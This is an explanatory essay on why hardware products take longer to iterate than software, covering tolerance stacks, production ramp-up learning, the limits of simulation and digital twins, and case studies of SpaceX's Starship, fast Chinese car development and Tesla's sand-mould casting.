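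The software habit Hawes borrowed most successfully was keeping one shared history of every design file. In *Four Years of the LumenPnP*, Hawes (2024) explains that his team stores circuit board designs, 3D models and wiring designs on GitHub, a service made for code. The team can automatically generate a parts list and the files a board factory needs from each new version, which removes one way of sending the factory an old drawing by mistake. Programmers can edit the same program separately and merge their changes, but two engineers who edit the same circuit diagram usually have to discard one version. Hawes's team therefore locks each file while someone is working on it, so engineers can work at the same time only on different files.

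Hawes still needed to do physical testing, despite his software habits. In 2021 he was showing new development work on YouTube every two weeks, until his followers told him to spend more time on lifetime testing, and he agreed. He had begun prototyping an automatic component feeder in early 2020, made dozens of prototypes and started shipping feeders in April 2023. By contrast, he replaced the machine's do-it-yourself kit with a partly assembled version only a few months after the first kits went on sale. That change mostly affected who assembled the machine, and it cut the customer's work from two weekends to under an hour. It also reduced faults, because Hawes's staff had built the machine before and customers had not.

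In 2020, Michael Lynch, a former Google programmer, built a device to control his home servers through a web browser, and he turned it into a business with seven people and $1 million in annual revenue. He recalls in *I Sold TinyPilot, My First Successful Business* that revising the hardware was among the hardest parts of the business, because each change meant looking for new suppliers and rethinking production. In 2023 he froze the design and stopped spending $100,000 a year on improving the hardware, and the company became much more profitable. He also handed assembly, stock and shipping to other companies, and in April 2024 he sold the business for $598,000.

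Hawes was glad he took work in-house and Lynch was glad he outsourced it, perhaps because Hawes was still changing his machine and Lynch had stopped changing his. A developer who assembles the product sees each fault as it happens, which is most useful while the design can still change. Once the design is settled, another company can make the copies. Two cases are too few to prove this, and Lynch changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of his relief came from freezing the design. The summary of Metacast's *Growing and selling an indie business* (2024), a podcast interview after the sale, quotes him as saying that "hardware is definitely out" for his next business.

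### What would an experienced team have avoided?

An experienced team would probably have avoided most of the faults in Berens's lamp. It would have measured the brightness before advertising it and checked the position of every pin before approving the mould. One reader with hardware experience advised Berens to use connectors that fit only the right socket, which prevents wrong connections much as type checking does in a program. Another replied that the designer usually gets the shape of the socket wrong too, and a third had seen technicians force an optical plug into a network port. Even so, an experienced team would normally test one complete board before building hundreds.

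Inspection is meant to catch faults like the knob and the cable. The mechanical engineer said that at larger companies, suppliers inspect parts before sending them, the company inspects them again on arrival, a record travels with each set of parts through the factory, and workers check the subassemblies and then the finished product. A maker of 500 lamps may not be able to afford all this. But unpacking and assembling a few painted lamps from the first batch would be much cheaper, and would probably have caught both faults before customers did.

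Even an experienced team would have missed the original delivery date. The general estimate for a new mould is 8 to 16 weeks. Adding two to four weeks for corrections, two for assembly, two for testing and five for sea freight and customs gives a total of 19 to 29 weeks. If the team had ordered a mould in mid-March 2025, the lamps would have arrived between late July and early October, not in May. Berens published his account on 1 February 2026, 46 weeks after mid-March. On these rough figures, mistakes, the brighter redesign and the tariffs together added at most 17 to 27 of those weeks, and fewer if the lamps arrived well before he wrote. Even if nothing had gone wrong, the work would still have taken at least 40 percent of the 46 weeks.

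Experienced companies are slow too. Eight Sleep, an established maker of temperature-controlled mattress covers, takes 12 to 18 months per release, according to an exchange in Stanford eCorner's *Challenges and Joys of Hardware* (2024). Y Combinator's *Advice for Early-Stage Hardware Startups* tells founders to allow at least a year between a finished prototype and delivery in any significant quantity, except for runs of fewer than 1,000 units. Berens's run of 500 falls under that exception, which makes his delay look worse for a beginner's project, but a larger run might have taken even longer.

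All these accounts come from people who chose to publish them, and most had reasons to be selective. Berens still sells lamps, Square's article ends by encouraging readers to try hardware, and Lynch's sale agreement forbids him to disparage his old company. People whose products never shipped have less reason to write, so the published accounts probably understate how often such projects fail. They may also overstate how dramatic the faults are, since an uneventful production run gives people little to write about.

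Khurana and Hodges interviewed 25 people and looked for problems that many of them shared, which partly tests whether Berens's experience was typical. Eighteen were founders, many with a software background, and seven were advisers or manufacturers who had worked with many such founders. The researchers found some of the mistakes Berens made, including vague specifications and weak testing. One founder discovered only after receiving the whole batch that the factory had substituted a wrong component without permission. But the researchers found their interviewees through personal recommendations, and they studied small producers, not established manufacturers. The interviews show that Berens's problems are common among beginners, though they can't show how much faster the same people would have been at a software project.

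The experienced people who answered Berens had run into such problems too. One had doubled the worst-case time and cost estimates for his first product and only just met the doubled figures. The owner of a firm that builds custom industrial controls said the one thing nobody checked still always seemed to be the thing that was wrong. Another reader's air-operated timer worked perfectly when he tested it in his workshop and outside his house. At the customer's site, the sun warmed the air in the tube, the pressure rose, and the timer stuck in the on position.

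## Why do so many faults appear only when production starts?

Skilled people usually build prototypes slowly, a few at a time, from parts they have checked. A factory works at full speed, using thousands of parts from many batches and workers who didn't help design the product. Many faults arise from one of these differences, so even careful prototype testing misses them.

### Parts that pass inspection but do not fit together

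No two manufactured parts are exactly the same size, so drawings include tolerances. When parts sit in a row, their deviations add up. If four parts sit in a row inside the scanner's housing, and each may be up to 0.1 millimetres longer or shorter than its target length, the row can be up to 0.4 millimetres too long or too short. Engineers call this the worst-case sum. If the housing has room for that much deviation, every scanner will fit together as long as every part is within its tolerance.

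If the housing has room for only 0.2 millimetres, the designer can halve each part's tolerance, but more precise parts cost more. She can also rely on chance, since four parts will rarely all be at the same extreme. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, sets out the usual estimate, called root-sum-square. It squares each tolerance, adds the squares and takes the square root:

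√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.2 mm

This assumes that the parts vary independently and that their lengths follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the target, with the limits three standard deviations away. On those assumptions, 0.27 percent of the rows will be off by more than 0.2 millimetres, so 27 scanners in every 10,000 will not fit together.

Factories usually find more failures than that. Scholz explains that machines rarely produce parts centred on the target. Cutting tools wear, and machinists sometimes aim for the large side because they can trim an oversized part but have to scrap an undersized one. He also cites an older finding that operators, when asked what tolerance they can hold, usually name about two-thirds of the true spread.

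If all four parts are off-centre in the same direction, their errors add up instead of partly cancelling. The table shows the effect on the scanner. In every row, at least 99.7 percent of the parts are within their own limits.

| Average length of each part | Scanners that do not fit together |
|---|---|
| On target | 0.27% |
| 0.02 mm too long | 1.2% |
| 0.03 mm too long | 4.3% |
| 0.05 mm too long | 50% |

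In the last case, nearly every part would pass inspection, but the parts of half the scanners would still not fit together. This problem may not appear in ten prototypes, because their parts often come from one short run and are nearly identical, and a technician who finds a part too tight can file it down.

### A different process, and more time

The change from printed to moulded plastic is only one of the differences between a prototype and a product. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes what happens when a drug company moves a complex product out of the laboratory. Highly trained staff have written the recipe using small batches and very precise equipment. Ordinary workers then have to follow it in a plant whose machines often cannot hold the same tolerances. Nor can a recipe for 10 grams be turned into one for 10 kilograms just by multiplying everything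 by 1,000. A vessel of the same shape with 1,000 times the volume has only 100 times the surface, so each gram has a tenth as much wall through which to lose heat, and a reaction that stayed cool in a flask can overheat in a tank.

Some faults appear only after repeated heating or wear, which takes time. When the scanner warms up, a ceramic component on its circuit board expands less than the board does. If the component is 20 millimetres wide and the temperature rises by 40 degrees Celsius, its edge shifts by roughly four thousandths of a millimetre relative to the board, bending the solder joint by that much. The joint may crack after a thousand heating cycles. A scanner that warms up twice a day would take more than sixteen months to go through that many. A test chamber that heats and cools it once an hour would take six weeks, which is still longer than most prototype tests.

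### What the drawing leaves out

Suppose the drawing of the scanner's clip names the plastic but doesn't mention recycled material. Moulders often grind up their own scrap and mix it back in, which saves money and usually does no harm. But each melting weakens the plastic a little, and a clip with too much recycled plastic may snap. The moulder has still followed the drawing, as the factory that made Berens's lamp did when it chose a cable length. The engineers tested clips made from fresh plastic, because there was no scrap to grind on the first day.

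Workers also know things they have never written down, such as how hard to press a part into place or which machine runs hot. A company may not notice how much it depended on them until they have gone. The United States once made a classified material for nuclear warheads, called Fogbank, then closed the plant and later needed more. By then many of the experienced staff had retired and few records of the process remained, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so the government had to recreate production from scratch. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that traced the trouble to a modern cleaning step, which removed an impurity present in the original ingredients. The first generation of workers had not known that the material needed the impurity, so even a perfect record of what they knew would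 have left this out.

### Why ten prototypes are too few

Testing a few dozen of Berens's lamps would probably have revealed a fault that affected 5 percent of them, but many faults are much rarer. If a fault affects 1 unit in 200, the chance that at least one of ten prototypes has it is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5 percent. With 500 units, the chance is about 92 percent. A 95 percent chance requires about 600 units, or about 30,000 if the fault affects 1 unit in 10,000.

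A new product usually has several rare faults. Suppose the scanner has 20, each affecting 1 unit in 200. On average, ten prototypes will reveal one of them. The engineers fix it, and then the first 500 production units reveal about 17 more. The factory may get the blame, although the faults were there from the beginning.

Even 500 units can be a smaller sample than they seem. If all 500 clips come from one batch of plastic, the company has tested only one batch, and the next may be more brittle. Software teams can get a large sample much more easily. If a web company with a million daily users shows a new version to 1 percent of them, it has 10,000 trials within a day.

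### Why the designers of two machines missed 22 problems

Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied why engineers fail to foresee such faults. They looked at two types of machine that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One used a laser to check the dots of solder paste on a circuit board. The other, a robot arm with a camera, placed components on the dots. The first machine of each type had been in use for at least 18 months when the researchers began collecting data. Through interviews, they identified 27 problems that had appeared in the factories, were serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Designers or users had known about five of them in advance. Nobody had foreseen the other 22, and factory staff were always the first to notice them.

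In five of the 22 cases, the designers lacked a fact that factory staff could easily have given them. In one case, a placing machine's camera had to find metal patterns on each board. It worked well with the green sample boards the factory had sent, but it sometimes failed on the light yellow boards the factory also used. The staff knew that the colour varied but did not know that the designers would care.

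In ten cases the designers had the information but did not see that it mattered. For example, they knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested the machine with adhesive tape because using paste in their laboratory would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste turned out to be firm enough to push a component sideways if its legs landed on their slopes.

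In the remaining seven cases, the information did not exist until the machine was in the factory. Most of these problems arose when users gained experience and wanted the machine to work differently. Two came from engineers working on other parts of the process. In one, they thinned the plastic film on top of the boards to spread a soldering chemical more evenly. The inspection machine's laser then passed through the film and reflected off metal inside the board, making the machine's measurements unreliable.

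More careful designers could in principle have avoided the first 15 problems, but von Hippel and Tyre argue that the search would have been enormous. A circuit board has a colour, a weight, a stiffness and many other properties. Its colour became relevant only when the designers decided to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only because of the particular camera and lighting they chose. Better analysis seems most likely to help in the ten cases where the designers already had the facts. Designers could not have caught the seven problems outside the first 15 by analysing the factory as it then was.

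The study covers two machines at one company and leaves out undiagnosed problems, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere. It does suggest that people can learn quickly in the factory, since most of the problems present from the start came to light within a month of installation. Engineers often had to go there to understand the problems. Tyre and von Hippel found in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (1997) that different settings contain different clues to the same fault.

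### Learning during the production ramp

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses a car plant's detailed defect records to show how quickly a factory learns. The records cover nearly 200,000 cars built in the year after a major redesign of both the car and the assembly line. The plant had first built a few dozen prototypes a week to find the worst problems, but when regular production began, the average car still had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and later in the year about 10. Defects per car roughly halved with every tenfold increase in the total number of cars built.

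Seven weeks into production, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent only a week watching the first. From the start they made slightly fewer errors than the first shift. Levitt and his co-authors infer that most of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and routines rather than in individual workers. That seems right, and it means a well-run factory can pass on much of its know-how without anyone writing it down.

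The plant could add workers without starting its learning again, but new versions of the car brought new faults, even though the designs were closely related. When the plant introduced a second version, its defect rate started far above the first version's and took four weeks to fall to the same level. A third version still had about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for the other two. Its launch also raised defects on the first version by almost 30 percent, possibly because it distracted the people who fixed problems.

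A factory can learn faster by running experiments, but experiments use machine time that could have made products to sell. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models this choice mathematically. Prices are often high early in a production ramp, so each lost unit is expensive, but what the factory learns early also improves all the units that follow.

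Suppose a line can build 1,000 scanners a week for 20 weeks, and 60 percent of them work. If it only produces, it makes 12,000 good scanners. If it spends the first three weeks on experiments that raise the share of good units to 90 percent, it makes 15,300. Running the same experiments after eight weeks of production would give 12,900, and running them at the end would reduce the total. In *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, Bohn and Lapré report a model in which, under some conditions, the best policy is to run only experiments at first and only production later.

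Chip factories follow a milder version of this pattern. They usually devote all their capacity to experiments while debugging a new process, then cut that to about 5 percent, and stop near the end of the product's life. Each experiment generally takes more than a month, even when its wafers go to the front of every queue, so one factory may have 50 in progress at once. Small improvements can justify these experiments. In *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, Bohn and Terwiesch calculate that raising the share of good disk drives by three percentage points can be worth about 6 percent of revenue.

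Changing the process during the ramp can undo some of this learning, because lessons about the old settings may not apply to the new ones. Since about 1991, Intel has therefore followed a policy it calls "copy exactly", under which it freezes the process and fits out each new factory with the same equipment it used in development, even when better machines are on sale. Terwiesch and Xu, whose work the Intel Foundation partly funded, show that postponing improvements can be worthwhile even if making them costs nothing. Waiting is most likely to help when the company initially understands the process poorly, learning is difficult, demand is growing steeply and the product will sell for only a short time. Most of Intel's competitors knew about the policy but chose to keep changing their processes.

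### What simulation can predict

Factories have to use machine time to find these faults because simulations do not reliably reveal them in advance. Simulations work well when the answer depends on shapes and well-known quantities. They can show whether a robot arm will reach a part without hitting anything, how far a steel bracket will bend, or which machine will limit a production line's output. They are much less reliable about friction, contact, wear and differences between batches of material, because small details that nobody has measured can change the result.

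Suppose clips slide to an assembly robot down a chute tilted at 20 degrees. A clip at rest starts to slide only if its coefficient of friction, the ratio of the friction force to the force pressing the surfaces together, is below about 0.36. If engineers measured 0.33 and used that in their simulation, every simulated clip would slide. On a humid day or with a slightly rougher batch of plastic, the real figure might be 0.38, and the clips would stick and stop the line. Wear would also change the chute's surface, so a value that was right at the start might be wrong six months later. The engineers could simulate a range of values, but they would first have to suspect that friction was the problem and know how much it varies.

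Physical models have the same limits. Bohn and Lapré describe a steel company that tested new equipment using scale models and water, which worked because water flows much as molten steel does. At Bekaert, a maker of steel wire, findings from small laboratories on average slowed learning in the factories, because the laboratories left out much of the complexity of hundreds of interacting machines. The company eventually ran most of its experiments in its home factory, on a production line set aside for learning.

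A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine, line or factory, often kept up to date with its measurements. In *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation*, Narayanan, Ajith and colleagues (2026) used one to plan the installation of a robot that sews denim shorts. They checked the robot's reach, arranged the equipment, left room for operators and tested whether the robot could keep pace with neighbouring stations. They temporarily stiffened the fabric so that the robot could handle it, and the robot followed a planned path without correcting itself as it sewed. This worked in the twin and in the laboratory, but on the factory floor changes in humidity made pieces curl, even within a single production lot, and the robot had trouble gripping and sewing them. The team concluded that offline tests cannot fully account for variation on the shop floor. Several of them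 work for Siemens, which makes the simulation software, so they had little reason to exaggerate its shortcomings.

There is little evidence that other twins do better. The review *Digital Twins and Their Applications in Modeling Different Levels of Manufacturing Systems* (2025) finds a lack of extensive validation in actual manufacturing. In two of the examples in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025), engineers checked a twin of a car-parts line against daily performance figures and another twin against a small laboratory line with two workers and two conveyors. A twin can predict a day's output accurately while leaving out friction, so a good match on output is weak evidence that parts won't jam. Engineers also have to build most twins separately for each use, according to the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning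 for Smart Manufacturing* (2026), so a new line often needs a new model with its own gaps.

### Finding faults sooner with data from the line

Better sensors can make up for some of this by quickly catching what the simulation missed. For their second installation, Narayanan and colleagues added cameras that found the curled fabric, lined it up and corrected the robot's path during sewing. The robot succeeded in 90 percent of 50 trials. The first installation had the same success rate over 70 trials, but on flat pockets, whereas the second had to sew the seams that give the shorts their shape, so we can't tell from these results how much the cameras helped. A 10 percent failure rate would also be far too high for most factories.

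Measuring earlier in the process can save more time than taking more measurements. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a fault in layer 10 of a chip with 30 layers, each of which takes two days. If engineers have to finish the chip to learn whether a fix worked, they wait 42 days. If they can test layer 10 directly, using a small test structure built into the wafer, they may know within a few days. They need to understand the fault well enough to know what to measure, and they still have to check the finished chips in case the fix has caused a problem in a later layer.

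Records from the whole line also help engineers decide where to look. In the car plant, a fifth of the assembly stations accounted for more than 80 percent of defects, and they were mostly the same stations from week to week. Engineers can also use sensor data to improve a simulation of a machine. *Digital Twin Technologies in Predictive Maintenance* (2025) proposes comparing each sensor's real readings with the simulation's predictions, then using the differences to adjust the simulation to that particular machine.

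If a factory builds 1,000 scanners a day and tests them all, a fault that affects 1 in 200 will turn up about five times on the first day, provided the test can detect it. This is much better than waiting for customers to complain, but the company has already paid for the moulds by then, and its sensors record only what someone thought to measure. The factory with the yellow boards could have logged the size and position of every board and still had no record of its colour. Production data also mixes causes together. If scanners fail more often on the night shift, the reason could be the workers, the cooler air or a batch of plastic that arrived in the evening, and the engineers may need an experiment to find out. Testing can also miss faults that develop later, since a solder joint that will crack next year can pass every electrical test when the scanner leaves the factory.

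## How far have the fastest manufacturers closed the gap, and what did it gain them?

The fastest manufacturers now develop a new product in a third to half the time it used to take. They did this partly by removing physically unnecessary delays, such as slow approvals, and partly by wrecking more hardware or testing less. Even a threefold speedup is small compared with the roughly hundredfold difference in time between a hardware iteration and a software iteration.

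### What are cheap changes worth?

Chip design is a good test of this question because designers can often build the same circuit in two ways. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a custom chip whose wiring is fixed at the factory. An electrically programmable logic device (EPLD) is a standard chip that a designer configures at her own desk. Fixing an error in an ASIC requires a respin, in which the factory makes a revised chip, while fixing one in an EPLD only requires her to correct the design file and program a chip again, often the same day.

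Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School studied the value of such freedom in *The role of flexibility in the development of new products* (1997) and compared ASIC and EPLD projects in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (1998). He did a field study of one Massachusetts firm, then collected questionnaires from hundreds of designers across the United States. For similar designs, the ASIC projects took 2.2 times as many person-months. Thomke attributes over 43 percent of the difference to how the teams experimented.

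Designers normally start with simulation, because a new design has many errors and simulation makes them easy to trace. As errors get rarer, designers find fewer per hour of simulation, and eventually testing a real chip becomes the better way to find them. A team with cheap prototypes can switch early, but one that would wait months for a chip has to keep simulating long after it has stopped finding many errors that way.

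Some teams switched from simulation to prototypes at the wrong time for reasons unrelated to the chips. According to *GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published the paper, some designers stopped simulating because the allotted time had run out. Rivalry between simulation and prototype teams also interfered with the switch.

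The study measures labour as reported by designers, not calendar time. Designers may also have chosen ASICs for the more demanding circuits, which could account for some of the difference that experimentation does not explain. Even at face value, a factor of 2.2 is modest. The time to build a prototype fell from months to hours, yet total effort fell by only a little over half, presumably because someone still had to work out what to build and why it failed. EPLDs also cost more per chip than ASICs in large volumes, so a company with a successful product may end up ordering the fixed ASIC anyway.

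### Flying rockets before they are finished

SpaceX speeds up rocket development by treating its test vehicles as expendable and usually starting to build the next ones before the current one flies. It builds Starship, a two-stage stainless-steel rocket, in its own factory near the launch pad in Texas. Between December 2020 and March 2021 it flew four prototypes of the upper stage to a height of 10 kilometres or more and lost all four during or just after their descent. The next one landed intact in May. The five flights averaged about five weeks apart, which is very fast for a machine the height of a 15-storey building.

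Tests of the complete rocket have gone more slowly. The first, in April 2023, ended in an explosion after about four minutes. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the fourteenth, on 28 September 2026, was the first to reach orbit. It released 26 satellites but ended early because an engine had shut down during the ascent. The fifteenth took place 46 days later, on 13 November. Barker's *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes* (2026) reports that it put another 26 satellites into orbit, but that the booster missed its planned catch by the launch tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded. According to The Straits Times' *SpaceX's Starship nears end of 15th test flight and return-landing attempt* (2026), the upper stage was still in orbit the next day, ahead of its own attempt to return to the tower.

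SpaceX made fifteen flights in under 43 months, or about one every three months. A round of iteration that needs a new mould takes about as long, for a far simpler object. SpaceX can move this fast mainly because it owns the factory, overlaps work on one vehicle with work on the next, and accepts failures that would end most programmes.

Starship took 14 flights to reach orbit partly because SpaceX aimed many of the earlier ones just short of orbit, so that a ship it could not control would fall into the sea. NASA's Saturn V reached orbit on its first launch, in 1967, after years of testing on the ground. But NASA threw away every Saturn V, whereas SpaceX wants to reuse both of Starship's stages, and a return from space is hard to rehearse on a test stand. So the comparison does not show whether testing in flight or on the ground is faster.

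SpaceX hasn't given up ground tests either. *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15* (Wall, 2026) describes a test on 27 October in which the company fired all six engines of the upper stage, Ship 42, while holding it down. The serial number is much higher than the number of flights partly because SpaceX used some ships only for ground tests and scrapped others when a newer design made them obsolete. Because SpaceX builds new vehicles while it is still testing earlier ones, a fault revealed in flight may already be in the next few vehicles, and the company must then rework them, scrap them or fly them anyway.

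The method also depends on flying without a crew. A carmaker can crash as many prototypes as it can afford, but it has to make sure the brakes work before it sells the car to customers.

### What did Chinese carmakers speed up, and what did they skip?

A new car typically takes about two years to develop in China and three to five years at established Western makers, according to Carscoops (2026). McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* gives similar figures of about 24 months for Chinese electric carmakers and up to 45 for mass-market manufacturers. Development involves several rounds of building and testing, and Chinese carmakers have shortened it both by making each round faster and by doing less work in total.

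Two Chinese investigations show where the time went. The business outlet LatePost published *解密“速成车”* (李, 郭 and 赵, 2026), and Jiemian published *【深度】“速成车”是怎样造出来的？* (武 and 周, 2026). Both titles refer to "speed-built cars", industry critics' term for models that rivals have rushed. The whole-model figures below come from Jiemian and the rest from engineers who spoke to LatePost. Soft tools are moulds and dies made of silicone, cast iron or steel plate. Toolmakers can alter them easily, but they wear out after a few hundred parts. Hard tools are the durable steel ones used for mass production.

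| Stage | Before | Now | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole new model | about 54 months | 18–24 months | 56–67% |
| One exchange between stylists and engineers | 1 week | 2 days at best | 71% |
| Building and testing cars with soft tools | 8 months | 3.5 months | 56% |
| Trial production with hard tools | 6 months | 4–5 months | 17–33% |
| Battery pack adapted from a proven design | about 18 months | 6–12 months | 33–67% |

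Proportionally, conversation sped up the most and work with hard steel tools the least, as we would expect if much of the old delay was organisational.

Reuse probably saved the most time. A carmaker that already has a platform (the chassis, drive system and electronics shared by several models) can buy the battery, motors and driver-assistance system nearly ready-made. One engineer told 武 and 周 that a new model on such a platform can take as little as six months. Companies also save time by copying. They take a car that sells well, improve a few of its specifications and lower the price, whereas one traditional carmaker spent 18 months on market research. An engineer who took apart several Chinese SUVs launched in 2013 found almost every chassis part in the same position as in one successful joint-venture model.

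Simulation helped too. To reduce drag, a team might compare 60 body shapes on a computer and discard half before making any wind tunnel models. Features that depend on software can wait until after launch, since the company can send updates to cars it has already sold.

But in the soft-tool stage, testing shrank more than building did. One engineer said that before 2022 his company spent four months making parts and assembling cars, then four months testing and correcting them. The two steps now take 3.5 months in total. A body-tooling supplier said electric-car makers want the first prototype in about 70 days, which would leave about five weeks for testing. By these figures, building has lost about seven weeks and testing about twelve. The numbers come from different people, so they are only a guide, but 李 and colleagues also found extreme cases in which engineers had less than a month to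 test.

Some parts now skip the soft-tool stage, so engineers have to predict which ones they can do without at that stage. One team expected few problems from building cars without the new seats, but then could not properly tune the chassis or test for noise, electrical interference and software faults. It had to fit old seats or suspend the tests.

Trial production, the next stage, also suffers. When hard tools are late, some factories run the trial with parts from soft tools, which can vary even within a day. Engineers then learn little from the trial about whether the real parts will fit together on the line. Some carmakers also skip the last set of battery samples, which engineers use to check that a faster line still makes good packs. One battery factory got faulty joints after it sped up its welding equipment and added weld points.

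The Korean report *中 신차 개발 5년서 2년으로 단축...안전·품질 검증 우려 커져* (설, 2026) describes an electric-car maker that replaced most of an endurance test with simulation. It was supposed to open and close a door handle 10,000 times, but it did so 2,000 times with real parts and simulated the other 8,000. If some form of wear begins after 5,000 openings and the simulation left it out, the test would miss it.

### What did the speed gain them, and what did it cost?

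The clearest gain is newer cars. The average Chinese-brand electric or plug-in hybrid model on sale in China is 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands, according to a consultancy's figures in *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by Mwanaspoti. A company that replaces its models this often can adopt a better battery years before a slower rival.

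Whether this makes money is less certain. A new model costs hundreds of millions of yuan or more, and the first 3,000 to 5,000 cars usually earn no profit. Suppliers that help one company move fast also help its competitors catch up. Several engineers told 李 and colleagues that companies rush because they fear their cars will look dated at launch, which suggests that much of the speed may only help companies keep pace with each other.

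The industry works long hours. Toolmakers work in two or three shifts, test drivers in two, and engineers take calls in the middle of the night and attend meetings at weekends. Suppliers bear much of the pressure. One toolmaker received a customer's final drawings ten days late but got no extension, and the customer told him that another company could have the job if he couldn't do it. Night shifts shorten the wait for a tool but don't speed up the machining, so a toolmaker that already runs its machines around the clock can gain little more from them.

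Testing is expensive, so it is an obvious place to save. Qiu Jincao, an official of a Chinese powertrain committee, told 武 and 周 that testing complete vehicles cost 400 to 800 million yuan in projects he had worked on. Materials for an early test car can cost 20 to 50 times as much as those for a production car. A company that builds fewer test cars saves money immediately, while the resulting repairs and recalls may come years later.

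There is still little evidence that rushed cars are worse. *中国新车开发周期缩短，安全性能否得到保障？* (郑谊, 2026) cites a J.D. Power survey that found 231 problems per 100 new electric and hybrid cars in China, five more than the year before. That 2 percent rise could have many causes. About 70 percent of the problems were design problems, which can include annoying screens and controls, rather than mechanical failures. *国民神车被点名，中国汽车开还“速成债”* (邢, 2026) reports that in August the industry ministry named seven carmakers after checking whether production cars matched the approved versions. Neither finding compares quickly developed cars with slowly developed ones, and many of the new models are too new to have rusted or worn out.

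Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026) reports on draft rules from October that would require at least one year of environmental testing for every new model. Eastmoney's *四部门发文 禁止“速成车”把车主当“小白鼠”* (2026) adds that several cars would have to go through extreme cold, then extreme heat, then extreme cold again, and that the maker would have to run a reliability test of at least 30,000 kilometres. Carmakers could use climate chambers only where the chambers work as well as road tests.

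The distance requirement is easier to meet than the seasonal one. A car that covers 600 kilometres a day finishes 30,000 in 50 days, and two shifts of drivers can finish sooner. Some traditional makers test through two winters and two summers, which 武 and 周 say makes it impossible to develop a car in under three years. Qiu said that these tests still reveal many faults that simulations and even climate chambers miss.

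### What happened to Tesla's sand moulds?

Tesla tried to make each round of testing cheaper instead of skipping any. It turned to moulds of printed sand for the one-piece underbody of a planned small car, to avoid repeatedly altering a huge metal test mould. According to The Star, a printer lays down thin layers of sand and glues each one in the shape of the mould, so a new version takes hours.

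One person familiar with Tesla's work said testing a design with sand moulds cost 3 percent as much as with metal ones, even with several versions. Two others said it took two to three months instead of six months to a year. If testing with metal moulds cost $4 million, as one specialist estimated for large moulds, testing with sand would cost about $120,000. Tesla could also place sand cores inside the mould to form hollow sections, then remove the sand from the finished casting.

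The first sand castings were a poor guide to how parts cast in metal moulds would behave. Sand moulds, like resin ones, cool the part more slowly than metal moulds, which changes the structure of the aluminium alloy as it solidifies. Many of the castings failed Tesla's crash requirements, and the specialists had to develop new alloys, adjust the cooling and add a heat treatment. Even then, Tesla would have had to buy a steel mould for mass production.

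It would also have needed a more powerful press. Tesla was considering presses with a clamping force of 16,000 tons or more, compared with 6,000 to 9,000 tons for those it already used, and they might have needed larger buildings. Presses that powerful could not hold the sand cores for the hollow sections. A gentler type could, but it worked more slowly. Printing moulds faster did not remove this trade-off, and manufacturers build machines this large to order.

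Tesla halted the plan in autumn 2023, within months of the first reports about it. *Exclusive-Tesla retreats from next-generation ‘gigacasting’ manufacturing process* (Shirouzu and Piovaccari, 2024) cites two people who said the company wanted to develop the small car faster and avoid costly delays in manufacturing. It went back to its proven method, which uses large castings at the front and rear and a separate middle section. Tesla also cancelled the car in February 2024, as its sales were falling and it was turning towards self-driving vehicles.

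The sand moulds probably did shorten the testing of each design, but Tesla judged that the remaining steps would take too long or carry too much risk. The company gave up a new process to finish a product sooner, as Chinese carmakers do when they reuse a platform.

### How much do nearby suppliers help?

Shenzhen, in southern China, is the best-known manufacturing district where an engineer can find almost every supplier within an hour or two. Its Huaqiangbei market has thousands of stalls selling electronic components, and the surrounding region is full of board factories, mould shops and assembly plants. An engineer can buy a replacement connector in the morning and fit it that afternoon. She can also visit the mould shop and spot a problem like the pins in Berens's heatsink before the toolmaker cuts any steel.

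A nearby supplier helps most with small parts and quick corrections, when transport takes longer than the work. Suppose the mould for the scanner's clip takes ten weeks to make and then needs three corrections, each with two days of work. If the samples spend four days in transit by air after each correction, the whole job takes 88 days. If the engineer collects them herself, it takes 76 days, a saving of 14 percent. For a simple circuit board that takes three days to make, avoiding the same flight cuts the wait from seven days to three.

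Suppliers' advice can save more time than faster transport. Eclipse, an investment firm, recommends having suppliers in the room while engineers are still designing. A supplier might point out that a rounded corner needs a special tool, but that making the corner half a millimetre larger would allow a standard one. Nobody then has to design, wait for or pay for the special tool.

In a district, a customer can also turn to another supplier when one is busy. But this helps only when the suppliers have different bottlenecks. If every board factory is short of the same laminate, as many are in 2026, a hundred factories in one city may all quote long waits. A market stall may have a scarce microcontroller in stock, but the price will be high and the part could be counterfeit.

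### How much of the delay is physical?

Some of the strongest evidence that organisation affects speed comes from companies that sped up while facing the same physical constraints. In the early 1990s, American and European carmakers narrowed the gap with faster Japanese rivals by managing suppliers as the Japanese did, overlapping more of their engineering work and strengthening project management, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*. Carmakers now seem to be catching up in the same way, with China as the model. TechSpot reports that Renault developed its latest Twingo in 21 months and plans to develop a small Dacia in 16, whereas such projects used to take three to four years.

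In Autocar Professional's *How Chinese car companies are forcing faster development times*, an executive who had run a global brand in China describes a fairly large change to one of the brand's cars. Western engineers said it would take 24 months, and Chinese engineers believed they could do it in six. Both figures are forecasts, and the two groups may have planned different amounts of testing. If six months was enough for the same work, three-quarters of the Western schedule was avoidable.

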